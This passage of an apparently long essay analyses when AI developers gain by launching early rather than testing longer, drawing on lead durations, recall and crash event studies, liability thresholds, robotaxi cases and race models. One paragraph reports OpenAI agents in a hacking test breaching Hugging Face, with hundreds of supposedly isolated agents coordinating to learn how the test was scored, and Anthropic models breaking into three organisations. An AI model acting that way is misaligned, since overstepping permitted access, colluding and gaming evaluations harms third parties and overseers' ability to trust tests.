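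Unlike private research, a public launch shows rivals what is possible and lets them start distilling the model. A developer that keeps a model in-house for two more months may lose two months of sales, but its rivals also start copying two months later. The commercial case for launching early can therefore conflict with protecting a technical lead.

Some technologies spread more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because the necessary factories and skills are hard to copy. AI developers depend on those chips, so access to them may give a much longer lead than a clever training method does.

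A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some indication of how much business a company might lose by falling behind. thezvi thinks the practical quality of its models slipped for a while relative to OpenAI's, and that this was one reason its growth slowed. Revenue still rose 47% over the previous quarter. Falling behind for a few months seems to have hurt the company without driving away most of its customers.

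### Whether a small lead can grow

Catching up could become much harder if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer with the best model would also have the best tool for research. Suppose two developers are on the same path, three months apart, and AI makes research four times as fast once a developer reaches a certain level. Before either reaches that level, the leader is ahead by three months of ordinary progress. After both have reached it, the follower still arrives at each point three months after the leader, but the leader now makes a year of ordinary progress in that time, so its lead in ability has quadrupled. If the leader can also use its better model to buy more chips, or to keep its methods secret, the lead in time may grow too.

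In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If this is right, making researchers wait two weeks for a new model could matter more than making customers wait two months.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would compound for long. Under scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, each further step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power. Arbel and Tokson expect chips, factories and electricity to limit progress even if research ideas become plentiful. They also argue that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, but self-improvement would not necessarily close the gap. In the example above, the follower's system does begin to improve itself, and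 the follower remains three months behind. The value of that lead depends on how much the leader can do in three months.

The evidence from late 2026 supports part of the argument. OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for each day a human researcher works, which suggests that AI has already changed how research is done. That doesn't mean progress is three times as fast, because testing new ideas requires chips, and Anthropic was short of computing power in the same year.

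So far there is little sign that any lead has become permanent. Anthropic had Mythos in February, but by the third quarter thezvi thought the company was struggling against OpenAI and its Astra model. A strongly compounding lead should be harder to lose. However, outsiders mostly compare models that customers can use, while developers keep more capable ones for their own staff, so a growing lead inside one company could go unnoticed for months.

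### A company's lead and a country's lead

A company can fall behind its competitors without its country falling behind. If Anthropic waits six weeks and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic may lose sales, but the United States keeps its position relative to China. A six-week wait that Congress imposed on every American developer would give Chinese developers time, but it need not change the order among American companies. Yet people often defend a company's speed by pointing to competition between countries. Arbel and Tokson, for example, quote American technology lobbyists who cited China as a reason to block state laws on AI.

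The benefits of a lead also differ between companies and governments. A company wants the profits, and can lose most of them if customers switch easily. A government may value even a short lead for reasons unrelated to sales. For example, if a country had a model that finds unknown flaws in software, two months could be enough to repair its own power grid, or attack someone else's, before its opponents had the same tool.

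Arbel and Tokson think a lasting military victory through AI is much less likely. Weapons technology has generally spread to other powers, so a country could make its advantage permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. They think an American lead in AI would be worth having economically, but in the same way as a lead in other industries. They accept that an AI far more capable than people could bring enormous strategic advantages, but consider it reckless to build one before anyone can reliably control it.

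Amodei worries more about a close contest. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American developers, and he called controls on chip exports essential because more chips always produce a better model. Arbel and Tokson have a similar view of what makes a lead last, and they favour investment in chip design, chipmaking and power generation. A country can keep this kind of lead without asking its developers to shorten their safety tests.

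### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that America needs to develop AI quickly now so that it can be careful later. If it were well ahead of China, he wrote, it could give up part of its lead at the most dangerous stage and use the time to make its systems safe. If the two countries were nearly level, neither would feel able to stop.

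The argument holds only if moving fast lengthens the lead, which is doubtful if the leader's discoveries reach rivals within months, as they did after o1. More chips or better security against theft would lengthen it more. The leader must also know roughly how far ahead it is, which is hard when competitors hide their best models. And a pause delays only the leader's system, so the follower still reaches the same dangerous point on schedule, unless the leader uses the pause to develop safety methods that the follower adopts.

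Leading companies have sometimes used a lead to make time for safety. OpenAI ran long tests on GPT-4 when it was well ahead, and much shorter tests when it had closer competitors. Two cases don't establish a trend, but they fit Aschenbrenner's claim that a narrow lead leaves less room for care. Anthropic is a partial counterexample because it held Mythos back despite having close competitors, although it won't slow the frontier alone. A company can use its lead for safety only if it is willing to let that lead shrink, and the developers that have gone furthest have given up a few months at a time.

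## What a harmful launch costs the company behind it

A company whose product hurts people may have to repair or recall it. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and a regulator may fine the company or stop sales. Employees may also move to a competitor, though researchers have measured this much less.

*Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) separates direct legal costs, such as lawyers and damages, from indirect ones, such as the sales a carmaker loses after a jury finds its car unsafe. A verdict can also raise costs in other cases. A carmaker facing several dozen similar lawsuits may take only five or ten to trial, and the results affect what it pays to settle the rest.

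The third condition for a real trade-off is that the company does not bear most of the harm. Testing this would require comparing everything the company lost with everything its victims lost. Researchers have mostly checked only whether the company lost more than it paid for repairs, fines and damages.

### How an event study works

Event studies use a company's share price to estimate what an accident costs it, since nobody can observe how many customers it would have had otherwise. Researchers first work out how the share price normally moves with the stock market, usually from several months of prices before the event. Suppose it normally rises and falls by the same percentage as the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of the bad news and the share price falls 4%, the abnormal return is −5%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is an estimated loss of about $5 billion in market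 value.

The researchers then subtract the direct costs. If repairs and compensation come to $2 billion, the remaining $3 billion is the reputational loss, meaning the profit investors expect the company to lose because people trust it less.

This method measures what investors believed that week, and they can be wrong. Other news may arrive on the same day. And since the reputational loss is estimated as what remains after subtracting direct costs, any direct cost that the researchers overlook makes the estimate too large.

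### Recalls and air crashes

In the best-known early study, published in 1985, the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman looked at American recalls of drugs and cars and concluded that in both industries shareholders lost far more than the recalls cost. In major car recalls, the company's value fell by nearly seven times the direct cost, according to Marcus and Bromiley's *The Rationale for Regulation* (1988). A penalty that large would give carmakers a strong reason to be careful even without a regulator.

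The result for cars has not held up well. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the study's 63 car recalls. They reclassified the data and removed recalls that were so close together that their effects on the share price overlapped, which left 29. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, reports that the average loss over 11 trading days was 2.48% in the original study and 0.31% in the re-examination, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

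Marcus and Bromiley ran their own version and found a loss in the two days around a recall, but it had almost vanished ten days later. Most of the loss came from Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s. Stephan's sample of 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles, excludes Chrysler and shows an average effect of about zero. A healthy carmaker therefore seems to lose little from an ordinary recall, perhaps because investors already expect a few each year.

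Managers also have to notice a penalty before it can deter them. Marcus and Bromiley recount that Ford's share price fell on the day a court acquitted the company over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after the company announced a quarterly loss. Ford's finance chief understandably concluded that he could learn nothing from the market's daily reactions.

Studies of other products find larger effects. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls across many industries from 1990 to 2014, and reports significant losses for the companies involved and short-lived gains for their rivals. Jarrell and Peltzman had instead found that rivals also lost money. The difference matters for AI because a developer that expects to gain from a competitor's accident has less reason to help prevent it. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* fits an economic model to recall data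 and estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. By that estimate, a firm that lost its entire reputation would keep most of its value, though some firms may depend on trust much more than the average firm does.

Air crashes allow a sharper test because only some are the airline's fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) split 56 fatal crashes into 34 caused by pilot error and 22 for which the airline was not to blame. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that after the pilot-error crashes the airline's shares fell by about 2.3% in two days, or $31 million on average in 1990 dollars. Airlines are insured for the aircraft and for victims' claims, so most of the drop reflected losses that investors expected in the future. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the drop, and the rest might reflect damage to the airline's reputation.

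Mitchell and Maloney concluded that an airline's share price does not fall because of a crash it didn't cause. Rose is more doubtful, because the fall after no-fault crashes was about half as large as after the others, but the estimate was so imprecise that the two groups may not have differed. *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015), a later study, gives fault more weight. It found that manufacturers' shares fell by nearly 0.5% after a typical crash, and that the effect differed strikingly depending on whether the manufacturer might be to blame.

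Passengers tend to avoid an aircraft only briefly after a crash. When a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were less than 10% below normal. Investors reacted much more strongly to a 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago that killed 273 people. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. Rose suspects that investors were responding to the regulator at least as much as to any loss of trust.

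### Harm to people who aren't customers

Pollution mostly harms people who live near a factory, few of whom buy what it makes. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) tested whether companies also suffer reputational losses for this kind of harm. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known fines for 148. The companies' market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, with no clear reputational loss on top. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the same result, and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either.

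These studies suggest that companies suffer larger market losses when they harm customers than when they harm bystanders. A passenger who hears about a crash has a selfish reason to choose another airline. A builder who buys steel from a mill that pollutes a river still gets the same steel at the same price, and so has no reason to switch suppliers unless they care about the river or worry that others do.

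The evidence for this is limited, because the studies used different methods and the car recalls show that customers don't always react either.

 

Harming bystanders can still cost a company a great deal if the law holds it liable. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion, nearly all of it for clean-up, fines and compensation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. The following July American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737 instead, which would take about six years, much less time than designing a new aircraft.

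The 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the 737 MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines dislike paying for. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

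Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, the automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months.

Investors can badly misjudge an accident, as they did with Boeing. Its shares fell by about 7% on the day of the first crash but reached a record high four months later. After the second crash, Boeing lost about $27 billion of market value in two days. In January 2020 the company estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines but not counting lawsuits or lost orders. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, which would put the 346 deaths at about $3.5 billion. By that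 crude measure, Boeing lost several times the value of the lives, mainly because it had to compensate airlines and couldn't deliver aircraft.

The families had less leverage than the airlines. Boeing agreed in a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in 2021 to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to the families, who could also sue separately.

Boeing delivered 806 aircraft in 2018, slightly more than Airbus. In 2019 it delivered 380 to Airbus's 863, and it still delivered fewer than Airbus in 2025. But airlines had few alternatives, because Airbus had sold its production for years ahead, and Boeing won more net orders than Airbus in 2025. An AI developer's customers can usually switch faster than an airline can.

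Rushing to compete with Airbus was not obviously a mistake, since Boeing might have lost much of the short-haul market while it designed a new aircraft. But the fatal decisions saved Boeing far less than losing that market would have cost. Boeing eventually changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how hard it could push the nose down, and regulators required simulator training. Giving the Southwest discount on all of its roughly 5,000 MAX orders would have cost Boeing about $5 billion, well under a third of what the grounding cost.

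### What AI companies have lost so far

The best-known fall in an AI company's shares followed an error that injured nobody. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by nearly 8% on the day Reuters reported the mistake, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. But Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and Google gave a disappointing presentation on the day of the report. Investors may have been worried mainly that Google was behind, rather than about the mistake itself. The shares had recovered by mid-May.

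AI companies have been sued over serious harm allegedly caused by their chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed that November.

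Marcus and Bromiley point out that an out-of-court settlement limits what customers learn about a product, so other users may not react even though the people harmed here were users like them. A settlement also leaves other victims without the kind of public verdict that, as Garber and Adams describe, can raise the price of every similar case.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025 is the clearest example of an AI company paying people who weren't its customers. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. Copyright law allows fixed damages per work, so authors did not have to prove how much each copy had cost them, but most victims of an AI accident would have to prove their losses. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly, which fits the finding that legal penalties make up most of the punishment for pollution.

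In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI and the research group Redwood published their own reports on the same day. Because the break-in happened during internal testing, delaying the public release would not have prevented it.

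Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in in September. At the end of the month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it can't be counted as a consequence.

Customers do not seem to have left OpenAI in large numbers. Press reports put its annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in mid-August, and the autumn estimates were all higher. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. These figures come from leaks, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the incident. It also lost time by pausing some of its training. Still, the commercial damage seems limited, which is roughly what the pollution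 studies would predict, since the victim was another company and ChatGPT worked as well as before.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, but its revenue also kept growing quickly that quarter.

There appears to be no sound event study of how a company's share price reacted to an AI incident in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic had none when it disclosed the break-ins. Alphabet and Microsoft are listed, but they earn so much from other products that most AI incidents would barely move their share prices. Anthropic's stock market listing will make the next incident at the company easier to study.

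### Losses larger than the company

Lawyers call someone too poor to pay a court award "judgment-proof", and Shavell (2005) explains how being judgment-proof weakens the incentive to be careful. People whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. Shavell's model is about individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms.

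Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $300 million would halve that chance. The measure prevents $500 million of damage on average (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $10 billion can lose no more than that. For that developer, the measure saves $50 million on average, so skipping it is cheaper.

The law affects how much a developer must have to lose before the measure is worth buying. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The measure is then worth buying only if the developer has more than $60 billion to lose, because 0.5% of $60 billion is $300 million, the price of the measure. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. If courts treat the measure as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole 1% risk of having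 to pay, and the threshold falls to $30 billion. The negligence rule works better here, as long as a court can tell afterwards what reasonable care would have been.

The largest developers are now worth far more than either threshold, so the prospect of paying for a $100 billion accident could in principle influence them. But a pandemic can cost far more. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that covid-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, without putting a price on the deaths. If a developer worth $1.4 trillion caused a comparable pandemic and lost everything, it would bear about a tenth of that cost. Victims would probably recover much less, because most of the company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, and few investors would expect any after such a disaster.

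## When launching first is worth the risk

A company that could launch today or wait has two amounts to compare. Waiting loses it some profit, *F*. In return, the extra safety work lowers the probability of a serious failure by *d*. If a failure would do total harm *L*, and the company would bear a share *a* of that harm, waiting saves the company *d* × *a* × *L* on average. It therefore gains by launching now when

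*F* > *d* × *a* × *L*

Suppose that waiting would lose a developer $2 billion in profit and cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%. A failure would do $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 20%. Waiting would reduce the total expected harm by 0.03 × $100 billion, or $3 billion, but the developer's share of that reduction would be only $0.6 billion. This is less than the profit it would lose, so it launches without waiting. It would wait only if it bore more than about 67% of the harm, because 67% of $3 billion is about $2 billion.

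The table shows how far each term would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the developer preferred to wait.

| Term | In the example | The developer waits if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost by waiting (*F*) | $2 billion | below $0.6 billion |
| Fall in the chance of failure (*d*) | 3 points | above 10 points |
| Total harm (*L*) | $100 billion | above $333 billion |
| Share of harm borne (*a*) | 20% | above 67% |

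Some of these changes are impossible, because testing can't lower the chance of failure by ten points if it starts at 5%. In this example, a developer worth less than $67 billion would launch however large the harm was, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

The rule also assumes that managers care only about average profit and that rivals don't react, and neither is quite true.

### What a delay costs everyone else

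The $2 billion is the developer's loss, which can be very different from society's. If customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, much of the money goes to the rival. But users lose the benefit of having the new model sooner, beyond what they would have paid for it.

Suppose $1.5 billion of the lost profit goes to rivals and users lose benefits worth $1 billion. The delay then costs everyone together $1.5 billion, half of the $3 billion it saves, but the developer still launches.

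If the model would help doctors catch cancers earlier, users might lose $5 billion by waiting, and launching early would be right for both society and the developer. A company can also be too cautious. If it could charge for so little of the benefit that it would lose only $0.5 billion by waiting, it would wait to save $0.6 billion, and patients would lose far more than the company saved.

One company's delay usually hurts users less than a delay by the whole industry, because they may be able to use a rival's model that is nearly as good. But if the rival's model is more dangerous, some of the risk moves to the rival as customers switch.

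Early launch is easiest to defend when the harm would be small or easy to undo, waiting would teach the company little, and users would gain a lot. A tool that transcribes doctors' notes might qualify, provided the doctors read what it writes. A model that finds flaws in other people's software is a harder case. The prospect of a lasting lead also favours early launch, but the benefit goes mainly to the company, because much of the extra profit is taken from its rivals. Leads in AI have mostly lasted months, which weakens the commercial case for hurrying, but that case is stronger when companies pay little for harm to outsiders, as has often happened.

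### Waiting to find out

The reduction in risk from waiting, *d*, depends on what the company learns in that time. If nobody tests anything, *d* is zero. If testing finds a serious fault, the company can repair the model or decide not to release it, a choice it may not have after launch. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value."

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) put this idea into a model of a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can replace an old technology with a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. The best plan is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest, go slowly, and speed up later.

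In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot give it up afterwards, and the annual damage from a disaster in a sector is one to five times the sector's output. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming only to about 8%. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. It takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8%.

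A more capable technology can justify slower adoption because it does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk, and they say the right values are hugely uncertain. Their result about companies is more robust. Companies count only their own part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early, just as a small *a* leads the developer above to launch. They may also start with the wrong uses, if the ones that are worst for the public are profitable for them. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation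 on social media.

One acknowledged weakness of the model is its assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and points out that the conclusion can change if people learn only through use.

A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on this. A product brings $1 billion of benefits a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also does $4 billion of harm a year. A year of wide use would reveal whether it does. The table gives the average result over two years, ignoring interest.

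| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Launch now, and withdraw the product after a year if it is harmful | +$0.5 billion |
| Launch now, with no way to withdraw it | −$0.4 billion |
| Test for a year with a perfect test, and launch if the product passes | +$0.7 billion |
| Test for a year with a test that catches half of harmful products, and launch if it passes | +$0.25 billion |

Launching first loses $0.2 billion on average in the first year, because a 30% chance of $4 billion in harm outweighs the $1 billion in benefits. But the company also learns whether the product is safe, and 70% of the time it is, which brings another $1 billion in the second year. Testing first is better only if the test catches nearly four in five harmful products, assuming the company can withdraw a product after launch. If it can't, even the weak test is much better than launching.

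Gans and his opponents disagree about how good tests are and how easily a launch can be undone, rather than about the logic. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects AI to be beneficial should slow adoption while learning more. A mildly pessimistic regulator might allow a little use to learn from it, where they would otherwise have allowed none.

### What deployment can and cannot teach

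OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models gradually makes them safer, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Users find faults that its staff did not think to look for, and society gets used to AI while the systems are still fairly weak.

Releasing a model can reveal faults that testing misses. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote. Test results had looked good, but users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Still, the company later admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off and that it had no specific test for flattery. A better test before release might have found the same fault without exposing users to it.

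Some harms are hard to find in a laboratory. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. All three depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. For example, a test can't show what schools will do about homework once a model can write good essays. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products that behave the same way in use as in the test, such as building materials.

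Deployment is much worse at revealing harms that are rare, slow or hidden. A developer with a million conversations a day will soon notice a fault that occurs once in 10,000 of them, but it may not learn that a user got help with a weapon until someone uses the weapon. Discovering a danger through use also doesn't help if nobody can undo the harm.

Even ordinary deaths are hard to measure when they are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Test fleets at the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive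 that far. Developers therefore could not prove the cars safe before launch, and would not be able to prove it quickly afterward.

One compromise is to learn from small-scale use. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Staged release follows the same reasoning, and it works for harms that a small group of users would encounter.

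### The case for imperfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm that waiting can do comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND. The study compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. More than 37,000 people had died on American roads the year before, so even a small improvement could save many lives.

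RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of the country's driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

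The early policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions that Kalra and Groves tried, and in the long term under all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. These results depend on what they put into the model. It does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve, so the user has to supply those figures (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). In the 2020 scenario, the cars improve quickly partly because they drive so much, an assumption a sceptic might doubt.

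The model also ignores hacking, as Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* notes. Someone who broke into the cars' shared software could crash thousands of them at once. Kalra herself warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lose the most lives of all. She thought the right time to launch was probably somewhere between slightly better than human and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a self-driving company and said he had no influence on the work.

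I would be wrong to apply the result to AI in general.

The argument for launching first is strongest when a new product replaces something that is already killing people, as an AI system that diagnoses disease might. Most AI models replace nothing so deadly, so delaying them by a few months does not cause a comparable number of deaths. A dangerous model could also do far more damage in a single failure than a car, since cars mostly crash one at a time.

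### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis (taxis without human drivers) offer a rough test of the break-even rule because three companies took different risks and at least part of the outcome is known.

Uber thought it had a great deal to lose by being late to self-driving cars, which Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until 2017, had called existential for the company. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her nearly six seconds before the crash, but the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and investigators found that the operator had been looking at her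 phone.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. In late 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, in exchange for a stake, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash was one reason, but the programme was also expensive and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business. A second crew member, though, would have cost very little and need not have delayed the programme. When *F* is that small, caution is the better choice under the rule, even for a company that bears only a little of the harm.

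Cruise, owned by General Motors, opened its driverless service to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and soon expanded to other cities. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

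The pedestrian was seriously injured, but by any ordinary valuation Cruise lost far more than she did, because a regulator could take away its permission to operate. No regulator has that power over most AI models. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been more open about the crash, and General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. It's therefore hard to say how much of the loss came from expanding too fast.

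Alphabet's Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, well before Cruise did. It then expanded slowly, and did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls it the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis.

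Waymo's safety record on city streets looks very good. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's claim that, over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied 50 million of the miles driven from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Austin was an exception, where the total crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths.

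These comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that Waymo suspended freeway trips in May 2026 after its cars failed to recognise construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Six days later, the DMV banned its driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere else.

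Deployment revealed the problem, and Waymo says nobody was hurt in the November incidents. But the company learned that the repair was inadequate only after cars were again driving into places where people might be working. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles driven by older versions are uncertain evidence about the current one. AI developers have the same difficulty whenever they replace a model.

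Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep its city business, which provides more than half a million rides a week, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless service. The comparison supports expanding in steps, but it does not prove that patience made Waymo the leader, because Waymo had a long head start and a parent company rich enough to pay for years of losses. Uber and Cruise may have hurried because they were behind.

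## How rivals turn one company's choice into a race

The break-even rule treats the profit a company loses by waiting as fixed, but the amount depends on what its rivals do. A developer that delays for two months loses two months of sales and keeps its place in the market if its rivals wait too, but it may lose customers for good if they launch. Each rival faces the same problem, so a company that expects the others to hurry has a reason to hurry, which gives the others a reason to hurry as well.

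Economists and computer scientists study this with game theory. A model specifies the players, their choices and how well each player does under each combination of choices. Researchers solve most of the models below by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Players can all be worse off in an equilibrium than if they had all changed their choices together.

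### Giving up safety for a better score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if they find that as bad as a disaster.

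Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, *s*, by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the rival would have succeeded with probability *s*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

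*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

More teams mean less safety. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness usually doesn't affect the outcome, but it is just as tempted to cut safety as it would be with fewer rivals.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, worked out from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
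|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

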